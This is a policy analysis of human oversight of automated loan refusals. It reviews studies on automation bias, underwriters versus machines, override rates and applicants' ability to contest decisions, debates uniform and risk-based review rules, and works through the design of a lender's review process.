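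*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is evidence against assuming that reviewers always defer to the machine. But predicting generosity in a game was an unfamiliar task, and none of the professionals had a manager who might ask why they had ignored a warning from the machine. The models' advantage may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers developed them on the same 528 people and did not test them on a separate group.

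The professionals had little insight into how much they relied on the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than the others. A bank will therefore learn little about automation bias among its underwriters by asking them.

### Underwriters against a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies real loans from an experiment that a large American car lender began in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to either an underwriter or an automated system that made the whole decision. About two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans, according to an earlier conference presentation of the paper (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021). Because assignment was random, neither the underwriters nor the automated system should have received easier applications.

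The machine's loans earned the lender a profit of about 29.1% on the money invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a difference of $270 on a $10,000 investment. About 21.9% of borrowers with the machine's loans defaulted, compared with 23.5% of those with the underwriters' loans. Interest rates on the machine's loans were also 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more. The researchers had to estimate future payments on many of the loans, but the gap in profit was similar among the roughly 19,000 loans that needed no estimates.

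The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* also reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. Lenders often refer these applications to a person.

Underwriters' pay explains part of the difference. In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussant's slides on the paper, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment linked to how their loans performed. They competed with other lenders for each loan. When a high-risk customer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made its offer less attractive. Underwriters therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit, and their loans clustered there. Among loans in this range, the default rate after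 three years was eight percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

Indarte asked whether underwriters did worse on complex loans because they could not analyse them or because such loans were easier to manipulate. If the underwriters lacked ability, the lender would need better tools or fewer human decisions, but if they were responding to their pay, the lender could keep them and change the bonus.

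The experiment is strong evidence about whether the underwriters or the machine made more profitable car loans. It is much weaker evidence about mistaken refusals, because the researchers had no data on rejected applicants. Indarte also doubted whether the results would apply to small business loans, where information that is hard to quantify matters more. Most importantly, the underwriters decided without seeing the machine's recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether they could correct it.

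In an earlier field experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) let lenders adjust a credit model, which is closer to human review. Jansen and colleagues report that human discretion "incrementally" improved on the machine's recommendations. This is compatible with their own result, since a person who makes worse decisions than a model when working alone may still know something that improves the model's output.

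Older research also found that people could add value. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2014) in collaboration with Vox EU, a researcher argued that loan officers were valuable despite their biases, even when an automated model had extensive repayment data. The researcher described an algorithm with more than 700 data points on each borrower, so the officers were compared with more than a crude scorecard. But a result from 2014 cannot show how much officers would add to a current model.

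### Facts missing from the file

Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex when default is hard to predict from the recorded data. The retiring couple's application would have been easy to assess, but the recorded data left out the severance payment.

Other bank staff told Züger and colleagues about similar cases. One banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The banker had never expected the bank to approve such a loan, but an employee understood the family's situation and processed the application by hand. The researchers call this work "special case handling" and regard it as a distinct role for people in automated lending. It requires employees who notice that a case does not fit the system and have permission to take it out of the automated process.

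The interviews suggest several conditions that affect whether employees use that permission well:

- **Latitude.** A risk analyst who reassesses the finances from the beginning can reach a different answer more easily than one who is expected to follow the system.
- **Incentives.** A bonus for accurate forecasts may make staff cautious, while one for the volume of loans may make them lenient.
- **Treatment of errors.** Employees who fear serious consequences for a single bad decision may be less willing to depart from a recommendation.
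- **Knowledge of the system.** Some staff greatly overestimated what their bank's software could do. An underwriter who thinks that a set of fixed rules is a sophisticated AI might assume that it has already allowed for a severance payment.
- **View of the job.** Most interviewees considered human expertise superior, but others thought the system's recommendations were more objective.

A financial researcher described a bank that would turn down a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good.

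These interviews show how a reviewer could help, but not how often reviewers do. Bankers may remember a family they helped by overruling the system better than the many files on which they agreed with it. Züger and colleagues did not compare the banks' decisions with fully automated ones, and they recommend that future researchers do so.

### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

The Joint Research Centre's experiment was mainly about discrimination. Its generic AI favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that it would not. The warning had little apparent effect. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one and rated the two about equally fair.

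The results on nationality are clearer. Professionals without AI tended to prefer Germans to Italians with otherwise similar profiles, and the generic AI strengthened this preference. The fair AI did not remove it among German professionals. Even if a bank leaves nationality out of its model, a reviewer who sees an applicant's nationality can still consider it.

The effect on gender is less certain. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. Gaudeul and colleagues report in the conference paper that the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, but in the detailed results of the longer report, they write that it reduced the bias against men. In both accounts, the generic AI moved choices towards men, and the professionals did not fully correct for it.

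The conference paper also concludes that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The evidence for this is mixed. People who preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but their preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for bankers and human resources staff as a combined group. It is weaker evidence about lending, because the main results do not separate the two professions, and bankers who worked without AI did not discriminate by gender or nationality.

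Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why reviewers might leave a biased recommendation in place. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that feedback, a banker who wrongly distrusts one group of borrowers has little reason to change.

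In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided government-backed loans to American small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their loan processing. The lenders bore no credit risk under the programme, so the study does not show how well they predicted default.

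Automation can also widen disparities. Indarte cites research by Fuster and colleagues (2021) that found it could widen racial disparities. An older study of one lender, *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, found that strict use of the bank's own scoring model led to more refusals of low- and moderate-income borrowers than either a simple judgmental system or credit bureau scores. A higher risk of default may have justified the extra refusals, so the difference is a reason to investigate the model but doesn't prove that it was unfair.

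### Why override records mislead

A lender with human reviewers might try to evaluate them by using its own records to check how the loans they approved against the model's recommendation turned out. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants, each with a predicted default probability of 15%. An underwriter approves 100 of them, and eight default. The underwriter seems to have predicted default better than the model, but two very different situations could produce this record.

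| | Default rate if all 1,000 had loans | Among the 100 approved | Among the 900 still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underwriter picks well | 15% | 8% | 15.8% |
| The model exaggerates the risk | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the first situation, the underwriter has found the safer applicants, and the lender should want more such reviews. In the second, the underwriter has done no better than choosing at random. The lender should correct the model and, if it breaks even at a 10% default rate as in the earlier example, lend to all 1,000. The lender cannot tell which situation it is in because it observes only the middle column.

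A manager could also make the opposite mistake and judge the underwriter reckless because 8% of the underwriter's borrowers default, compared with, say, 3% of the bank's ordinary borrowers. The underwriter's borrowers came from a group that the model rated much riskier, and lending to them is still profitable at an 8% default rate.

The records are even less useful for judging overrides in the other direction. If an underwriter refuses 50 people whom the model would have approved, none of them gets a loan, so the bank never learns how many would have repaid. An employee could therefore wrongly refuse people on a gut feeling for an entire career without the mistakes showing up in the loan records.

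Reviewers also do not choose at random which decisions to change. An underwriter may be more likely to reverse a refusal for someone who comes to the branch with a folder of documents. Such people may be unusually organised and repay well for that reason, so their good record would not show that the bank could safely reverse refusals of people who never came in.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications each to a strict and a lenient underwriter. The strict one approves 600 applicants, of whom 18 default. The lenient one approves 700, of whom 38 default. If the lenient underwriter approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 loans account for about 20 defaults. At that 20% default rate, the lenient underwriter is approving too many applicants.

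This comparison gives the bank information about some people whom one underwriter would have refused. The bank learns nothing about the 300 in each group whom both would refuse unless it lends to some of them. The comparison also fails if the two underwriters favour different kinds of applicant.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate, which is the share of decisions that reviewers change, is much easier to measure than the quality of those changes. For a bank that reviews refusals, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of refusals that are mistaken, *c* is the share of mistaken refusals that the reviewer reverses, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer reverses. The bank observes the override rate but not *e*, *c* or *f*.

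The table gives invented figures for four banks that each review 1,000 refusals. A refusal counts as mistaken here if a lender with all the relevant facts would have approved the application.

| | Mistaken refusals | Mistakes reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 15 | 5 | 2% |
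| Poor model, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% |
| Accurate model, overgenerous reviewer | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20% |

At the two banks with a 2% rate, the careful reviewer misses two mistakes and the inattentive one misses 185. A higher rate would not be reassuring either, because the overgenerous reviewer approves 190 loans the bank should have refused and still misses half of the mistakes.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals went against the AI's strongest recommendations almost half the time, yet the borrowers chosen by bankers with the generic AI repaid about ten points less than the applicants it recommended would have. Choosing between two applicants is not quite the same as overriding a refusal, but the experiment shows that frequent disagreement with an AI is not evidence of good judgment.

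Override rates also depend on which files reach the reviewer. An analyst at a German bank who receives only yellow-light applications, which are borderline, might reasonably approve half of them. An underwriter who checks red-light ones should reverse far fewer. Comparing their override rates, or those of two banks with different referral rules, would be meaningless.

A change over time at one bank is more informative. If the rate rises from 2% to 10% in a month while the referral rules stay the same, then the model, the applicants or the reviewers have probably changed. The rate alone doesn't show which, but it gives the bank a reason to examine the files.

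### Whether applicants can spot a mistake

Reviews that happen only on request depend on the applicant noticing that something is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how different explanations affect people's ability to notice this. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions. Participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each decision.

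One decision was a correct approval and another a correct refusal. The other three were mistaken refusals, each with a different fault:

- The algorithm used wrong data. It counted a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- It relied too heavily on one factor. It refused someone with an income of £180,000 purely because of debt collection accounts.
- It ignored a relevant factor. It refused someone without considering an income of £280,000.

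The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, alongside the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and effect. The third added averages and sources for those factors, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of participants who correctly challenged each mistaken refusal.

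| Fault | All available data | Factors used | Factors used, with averages and sources | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Most people noticed wrong data whatever explanation they received. They were worse at recognising faulty reasoning, especially when the explanation told them more about how the algorithm worked. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

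Between 76% and 78% of people who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt confident about challenging a decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the list of available data. Yet the people who learned more did worse overall. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been misleading, as with the bankers who misjudged their own reliance on AI.

The study did not compare explanations with no explanation, so it does not show that lenders should keep their reasoning secret. Three of the four refusals in the study were mistaken, which is an unusually high error rate. Someone who challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, close to the 82% average of the best group. But about 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they were not simply objecting to everything.

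Real applicants might do better or worse than the participants. The retiring couple's refusal resembles the case participants found hardest, in which income was ignored. But the couple would know their own finances, while participants had to absorb a stranger's from a table. Participants could, however, challenge a decision with a click, and FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that every message told them how the algorithm had helped and that they could object. A refused applicant may get a vaguer letter and have to find the right department.

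The participants were consumers, so the results do not show how explanations affect trained underwriters. Underwriters who see the model's rule might also check only that the model followed it, but experienced ones might know when the rule is wrong.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The studies give little support to the idea that adding a person automatically makes decisions more accurate, and they conflict over whether people can improve them at all. The European bankers did not improve on their AI's advice, and the American underwriters made worse car loans than a machine, but Costello, Down and Mehta found a small benefit from human discretion. Differences in the information available to people may explain much of this conflict. The bankers saw the same few characteristics as the AI and could not telephone anyone. The employee who helped the parents on leave understood something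 about them that the automated process could not handle. The evidence is consistent with reviewers helping most when they can obtain new facts, though none of the experiments tested this directly.

The evidence on automation bias is similarly mixed. The bankers gave too little weight to good advice, while the consumers became more accepting of bad decisions when they saw the rule behind them. A language model that wrote a fluent case for refusing a loan might persuade reviewers more easily, but both experiments tested only systems that produced ratings or simple decisions.

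Automation can help applicants whom loan officers discriminate against, as Howell and colleagues' results suggest, but it can harm those whom a model discriminates against. Adding a reviewer to a biased model may expose applicants to both the model's bias and the reviewer's. Accuracy and fairness can also conflict. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the borrowers picked by the discriminatory AI repaid more than those picked by the fair AI, so a bank that judged its reviewers only by repayments would have encouraged them to follow the discriminatory AI.

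The evidence on contestability covers only the first step toward correcting a mistaken refusal, which is noticing the problem. In the FCA experiment, 51% of people whose refusal ignored a relevant fact noticed this, but only 40% did with one of the explanations. The experiment did not follow anyone through an appeal, so the figures for the later steps here are invented. If half of those who notice complain, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they receive, about 20% of the mistaken refusals are corrected in the first case and 16% in the second.

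## The arguments over when human review is necessary

Debates about human review often treat three requirements as one. A rule can require a person to approve each refusal before it takes effect, to be available afterwards to applicants who object, or to be accountable for the system as a whole. A bank can meet any one of these without the others. If an underwriter signs off on a refusal but nobody reads the applicant's objections, the bank has met the first requirement but not the second. If software refuses the applicant and a named manager answers to the regulator for that software, the bank has met only the third. Most arguments for a uniform rule support only one or two of these requirements, while those for a risk-based rule are mostly objections to requiring approval in advance.

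*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the related argument that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem, so claims to a human decision are about when a person takes part. Even at the most automated lender, people chose the data and set the cutoff, so the couple's complaint is that nobody took part after they applied.

### Whether applicants are owed a person

One argument for a uniform rule is that people deserve a human answer to a serious request, such as a loan application, because a refusal can change how someone lives. A system that decides from data alone uses only what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called a person's "data shadow". On this view, that treats the applicant as an object, so a lender that respects its applicants must have a person decide.

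Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, a human presence by itself makes a decision more humane. In the weaker one, the person matters because of what they do, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or letting the applicant contest the result.

The strong version would justify requiring approval in advance. But an underwriter who confirms 400 refusals a day never speaks to the couple, and they may not know she exists, so it is hard to see how her signature shows them respect. The weaker version is more convincing. It supports a right to be heard by a person who can change the result, and the couple could exercise that right after the refusal.

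In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by means other than protecting human decisions. In lending, that might mean letting applicants see and correct the data before the bank decides.

Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the data was gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. If the same is true of credit decisions, applicants may resent a credit bureau's score even when an underwriter considers it carefully.

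Another argument concerns equality. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that well-off people receive while others deal with machines, and finds examples in legal services and online content moderation. Similarly, a wealthy bank client can phone an adviser who knows her and will process her application by hand, while someone who wants to borrow €2,000 is assessed with an automated scorecard. A risk-based rule could widen this gap if it treated larger loans as riskier and so reserved human underwriters for them.

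One reply is that human treatment is a privilege only when it leads to better decisions, and the underwriters in the American car loan experiment did worse than the machine. But the couple would clearly gain from an adviser who knew about the severance payment. A lender could also treat applicants equally by giving them all the same right to ask for a review, without requiring human approval in advance.

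### Facts that only the applicant can supply

A second argument for having a person consider every refusal is that a model can use only the data it receives, and some applicants' finances depend on other facts. A person can recognise those facts and judge how much they matter. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations".

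Huq retells a case that seems to support this view. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

The premises are sound, but it does not follow that a person should approve every refusal. Taylor got help from someone who investigated. An underwriter who had only the couple's form would repeat the system's mistake, so this is mainly an argument for making human review available. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a paper about American government systems, points out that a challenge to one decision can also uncover an error that affects many others.

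Moral considerations probably matter less in lending than in criminal justice, because a lender mainly has to decide whether the borrower can repay. In sentencing, Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately.

A review after the decision can come too late. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found errors in 93% of cases, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

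The Michigan figures are not from an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. An error rate of 44% also does little to recommend human review. But the case shows that approval in advance is most valuable when people cannot contest an accusation because they have not seen it. A refused applicant at least knows about the refusal. The cardholder whose bank cut her limit without warning was in a position closer to that of the people in Michigan, so she has a stronger claim than the couple to human review beforehand, or at least to advance notice.

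### A right to a better decision

Huq tests four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision:

- accuracy across the whole population
- a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons
- the complaint that machines fail to give reasons or treat people as individuals
- wider harm to society.

Huq finds that none of the arguments for a right to a human decision justifies such a right in general, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

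Huq gives an example of what people can lose by insisting on human judgment. In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a much lower success rate.

Huq mainly discusses decisions by the state, but the proposal also suits lenders, which already measure calibration. A credit model is well calibrated, in the usual statistical sense, if about 19% of the applicants to whom it gives a 19% probability of default would in fact default. Calibration is a useful standard for a model but does little for the couple. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants with no recorded income, 50 have large severance payments. One of those 50 would default, as would 190 of the other 950. A model that gives all 1,000 a probability of 19% is almost perfectly calibrated,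 yet it overstates the risk for the 50 nearly tenfold.

The bank could correct its form only after learning that a question is missing, and some applicants will always have circumstances that no form covers. A right to a well-calibrated model would therefore work best together with a right to present missing facts to a person.

### Rules that firms cannot easily game

Supporters of a uniform rule also argue that it is easier to enforce, because a supervisor does not have to judge the firm's own risk rating. The Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents consumers as well as employees, defended such a rule when it opposed the changes to Article 22.

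Supervisors can easily check that a firm has a human reviewer, but not whether the reviewer improves its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found that rules limited to "solely" automated decisions encourage organisations to add token reviewers, as Article 22 of the GDPR has done. A uniform rule may therefore remove the problem of lenient risk ratings but lead to careless reviews.

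A supervisor can test human review on request more easily than human approval in advance. It could submit objections on behalf of volunteers who had been wrongly refused and see whether a person replied, how long the reply took and whether the decision changed. Approval in advance can't be tested this way, because the applicant sees only the result.

How easily anyone can enforce a right to object also depends on its wording. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people should get notice and a fair hearing. They want it in addition to system-wide regulation. They distinguish four types of right. It can be a rule, with its content fixed in advance, or a standard, which someone interprets afterwards, and it can concern mainly the procedure or the result. For a refused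 loan, the four types might look like this:

| | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | An employee who can approve loans must answer every objection within 30 days | The lender must reverse any refusal based on a debt that belongs to someone else |
| **Standard** | The lender must give every objection a fair hearing | The lender must reverse any unreasonable refusal |

The rule about procedure is the easiest to check and would guarantee the couple an answer, though possibly a bad one. The rule about the result would not help them, because their problem is a missing payment, not a stranger's debt. The standard about the result would probably help, but they might have to argue with the bank over what "unreasonable" means. A legislator who wanted both certainty and protection against unforeseen mistakes would need to combine at least two of these.

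### Who answers for a refusal

One argument for a law that puts a person in every decision is that software can't be punished, so nobody will answer for a wrongly refused loan if no person decided on it. It is a mistake to infer that nobody will answer, because the UK's Senior Managers Regime makes a named manager answer for a lending system even if that manager never sees an application.

Assigning a reviewer to every file can even lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

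Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a critical tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's design had given the operators misleading information and its managers had ignored recurring problems with a filter.

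An underwriter whose screen shows the couple's income as zero is in a similar position. If a newspaper discovered that the bank had refused hundreds of retiring couples, executives could blame the underwriters who had signed the refusals. But Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly after highly publicised accidents. A single refused loan rarely attracts publicity, so the concept applies better to a lending scandal than to routine underwriting.

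Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An underwriter with a minute per file and no way to contact applicants lacks at least the time and the information. The managers who chose the form, the model and the number of staff had more control over the decision to refuse the couple, and an accountability rule should apply to them first.

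### What it costs to review everything

The main practical argument for a risk-based rule is that reviewers have limited attention. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If they must review every decision, they have less time for the cases that need it.

Whether a bank should concentrate its reviewers' time on some decisions depends on how well it can predict where the mistakes are. Suppose a bank refuses 12,000 applications a month, 360 of them mistakenly, and has 600 hours of underwriters' time to review them. It can spend three minutes on every refusal or half an hour on each of 1,200. Assume that an underwriter catches 10% of mistakes in three minutes and 70% in half an hour.

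| Refusals reviewed | Mistakes among them | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 360 | 36 |
| 1,200 chosen at random | 36 | 25 |
| 1,200 chosen well | 144 | 101 |

Concentrating on a tenth of the files is better only if they contain more than about a seventh of the mistakes. A bank that selects applications near the cutoff may fall short of that share, because it will miss clear refusals like the couple's. If applicants identify the files that need attention by objecting, the bank gets information it could not have obtained from the scores.

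A regulator could also require enough staff hours to review every refusal properly, but this would be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer service agent. The letter argues for matching oversight to risk, but it lists a rejected loan among the cases that may warrant human judgment.

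The financial industry takes a similar position. In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, GFMA opposed any wording that could seem to require human oversight "in all circumstances or for all use cases". It preferred automated controls to manual checks that add no value, but its examples were lower-risk and internal uses, which it contrasted with uses that affect customers. Its letter is therefore a good argument against requiring a person to approve every document summary, but not against giving refused borrowers access to a person.

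Speed is another reason to allow exceptions. A bank has perhaps a second to block a fraudulent payment before the money leaves, so a block that needed a person's approval first would come too late. The customer still needs someone to contact if the payment was genuine, and a manager still has to be accountable if the system blocks too many genuine payments. A loan refusal is less urgent. A bank could approve good applicants immediately and hold refusals for a person to review the next day, and most applicants would lose little by waiting. Crootof and colleagues point out that delay can even be useful, since requiring a person to approve individual trades, for example, could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading.

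Review can also make decisions less consistent. Two people who submit identical forms should get the same answer, but one underwriter may override the model when another would not. Green warns that overrides can introduce this inconsistency, and Crootof and colleagues note that too much tailoring sacrifices the fairness of treating like cases alike. The objection is strong when underwriters act on instinct but much weaker when they act on new facts, because the couple and an unemployed applicant without savings are not like cases, even if their forms look identical. A bank could limit the problem by allowing overrides only for reasons that the underwriter records and would apply to anyone else.

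The last argument is that human and AI decisions should be treated alike when they cause equal harm. A mistaken refusal hurts an applicant just as much whether a person or a model made it. GFMA accordingly asked the Financial Stability Board to clarify that using AI in an existing process "should not automatically create an assumption of increased risk". But an underwriter who misjudges severance payments affects only the applications she handles, while a model that makes the same mistake affects every applicant, so the total harm may be greater.

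If mistaken refusals by people are just as harmful as those by software, applicants refused by an underwriter should have the same right to a second opinion as those refused by software. Lenders may not like this implication. Equal harm is an argument for technology-neutral rules, which can be uniform.

### A purpose for each reviewer

Some critics doubt that either kind of rule will work if it relies on human reviewers. Green finds that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that policies assign them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A bank might hesitate to let a crude model refuse people, but go ahead once it had hired someone to sign the refusals. The criticism applies equally to a bank under risk-based rules that lowers a model's risk rating because a person reviews its decisions, and to a bank under uniform rules that answers every complaint about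 its model by mentioning its appeals desk.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public would review this justification before the agency could proceed. A private lender has no electorate, but its supervisor could do part of this review. Before the lender introduced automatic refusals, the supervisor could ask it to show that its reviewers catch deliberately planted mistakes.

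Crootof and colleagues object to legislators adding a person to fix a weakness in an algorithm without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide. They identify nine roles that a person might play and recommend that rules specify which ones the person should fill, because each requires different powers. The table applies seven of these roles to refused loans.

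| Purpose | What the person needs | When the person should act |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mistakes | The power to change the decision, and often new facts | After an objection, or earlier if they can contact the applicant |
| Give reasons | An understanding of how the system reached its result | When the applicant asks |
| Show respect | Time to listen | When the applicant asks |
| Take over if the system fails | The power to stop it, and enough trained colleagues | During the failure |
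| Answer for the outcome | Control over the model, the staff and the budget | Throughout |
| Slow the process down | The power to hold refusals back | Before each refusal |
| Keep underwriters employed | A job | Before each refusal, which creates the most work |

Only the last two purposes clearly require a person to act on every refusal in advance, and people seldom cite either as a reason for wanting human approval in lending. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals may defend their jobs by claiming to be needed to correct errors. If bank employees made this argument for human approval, a regulator could ask how many mistaken refusals they reverse, and whether requiring a better model would prevent more.

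## Designing human review of refused loans: a worked example

A hypothetical online lender in the euro area makes personal loans of up to €20,000, and its software refuses 30,000 applications a year. EU law entitles any refused applicant to ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the lender can choose which other refusals its underwriters review, what information they see, and how it checks their work.

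The example borrows many details from the United Kingdom. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains how a firm should review an automated decision when someone objects. The guidance was not yet final in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and the ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. Since 2011, large UK banks have run an appeals process for small businesses that are refused loans, and its independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, reported on the results for years.

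### Refusals that go to a person automatically

The software holds back the refusal letter and sends the file to an underwriter if the score is close to the cutoff, if the data are missing or contradictory, or if the applicant may be vulnerable.

The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 10%, and treats scores between 10% and 12% as close. A single new fact could change the decision for these applicants, but finding it may not require a person. *Contestability on the Margins*, which is about public services, suggests that an algorithm could request more information when a case is near the decision boundary. The lender could request three recent payslips from these applicants through its website and recalculate the score. An underwriter would then need to read only the documents that the software could not interpret.

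Contradictory data are a better sign that the software has misunderstood someone. The retiring couple were nowhere near the cutoff, but their file showed no income and a large bank balance. The lender therefore refers any applicant with no recorded income for human review if their savings would cover a year of repayments. It also refers files in which the income the applicant typed differs from the income in their account by more than a fifth. Checking for typing errors is sensible because German bank staff often told Züger and colleagues that consumers' input errors were an obstacle to getting credit.

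The lender can identify vulnerable customers only if they say they need help or an employee notices. A recently widowed man, for example, may not know which accounts are now his. A flag on his file sends it to a trained underwriter, who phones him. The flag does not affect his score, and the underwriter sees "prefers to talk by phone" instead of a diagnosis, because EU law bars lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness.

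UK banks took a similar step when they added "refer" stages, in which staff looked at a proposal again before declining it. Griggs credited these stages with much of the fall in overturned refusals, according to the trade publication MPA. City AM's *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* reports that the share of appeals that succeeded fell from almost 40% in 2011 to 20.8% in 2014. Most of this early fall came from a rise in appeals, from 2,177 in 2011 to 2,810 in only nine months of 2014. The number of successful appeals fell much less, from roughly 870 in 2011 to an annual rate of about 780 in 2014.

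### Refusals that go to a person on request

These rules select 5,000 refusals a year. The other 25,000 applicants get a refusal from the software and have to request a review if they want a person to look at it. Some will have facts that don't appear in the data, such as a signed contract for a job that starts next month.

Few small businesses appeal when a bank refuses them a loan. RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013) reports that UK banks declined 102,900 applications from small businesses in the year to March 2013, and that only 3% of those went to appeal. Only 13% of small businesses knew about the appeals process. ISME's *Quarterly Bank Watch Report Q4’25* (2026) found that 29% of the Irish small firms it surveyed knew of their banks' appeals procedures, down from 64% a quarter earlier. The survey had only 40 respondents, which probably explains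 the size of the drop, but even in the earlier quarter more than a third of firms did not know of the procedures.

The lender therefore lets applicants request a review through a button or telephone number in the refusal message, directly below the main reasons for the refusal. In its draft, the ICO also tells firms to explain, when they deliver a decision, how to challenge it. Some applicants will still need help to make their case. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends that systems ask people whether they want to be put in touch with someone who can help, instead of only listing contact details. The lender could offer to arrange a call from a debt advice charity.

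Under Bank of Scotland's *Lending Appeals*, businesses can appeal against the conditions of a loan but not its price. TSB's *Appeal against a decline decision*, a page for personal customers, covers refused loans, overdrafts, accounts, cards and increases in card limits. It does not mention cuts to card limits, so the cardholder who lost three quarters of hers would have to complain in some other way. The invented lender accepts requests to review refusals, smaller loans than the applicant wanted, and worse rates.

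### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The underwriter first sees the application, the account history, any documents and the applicant's explanation, but not the score. She writes a provisional decision in a sentence or two. The screen then shows the score, the factors that lowered it and a list of the model's known blind spots, and she makes the final decision.

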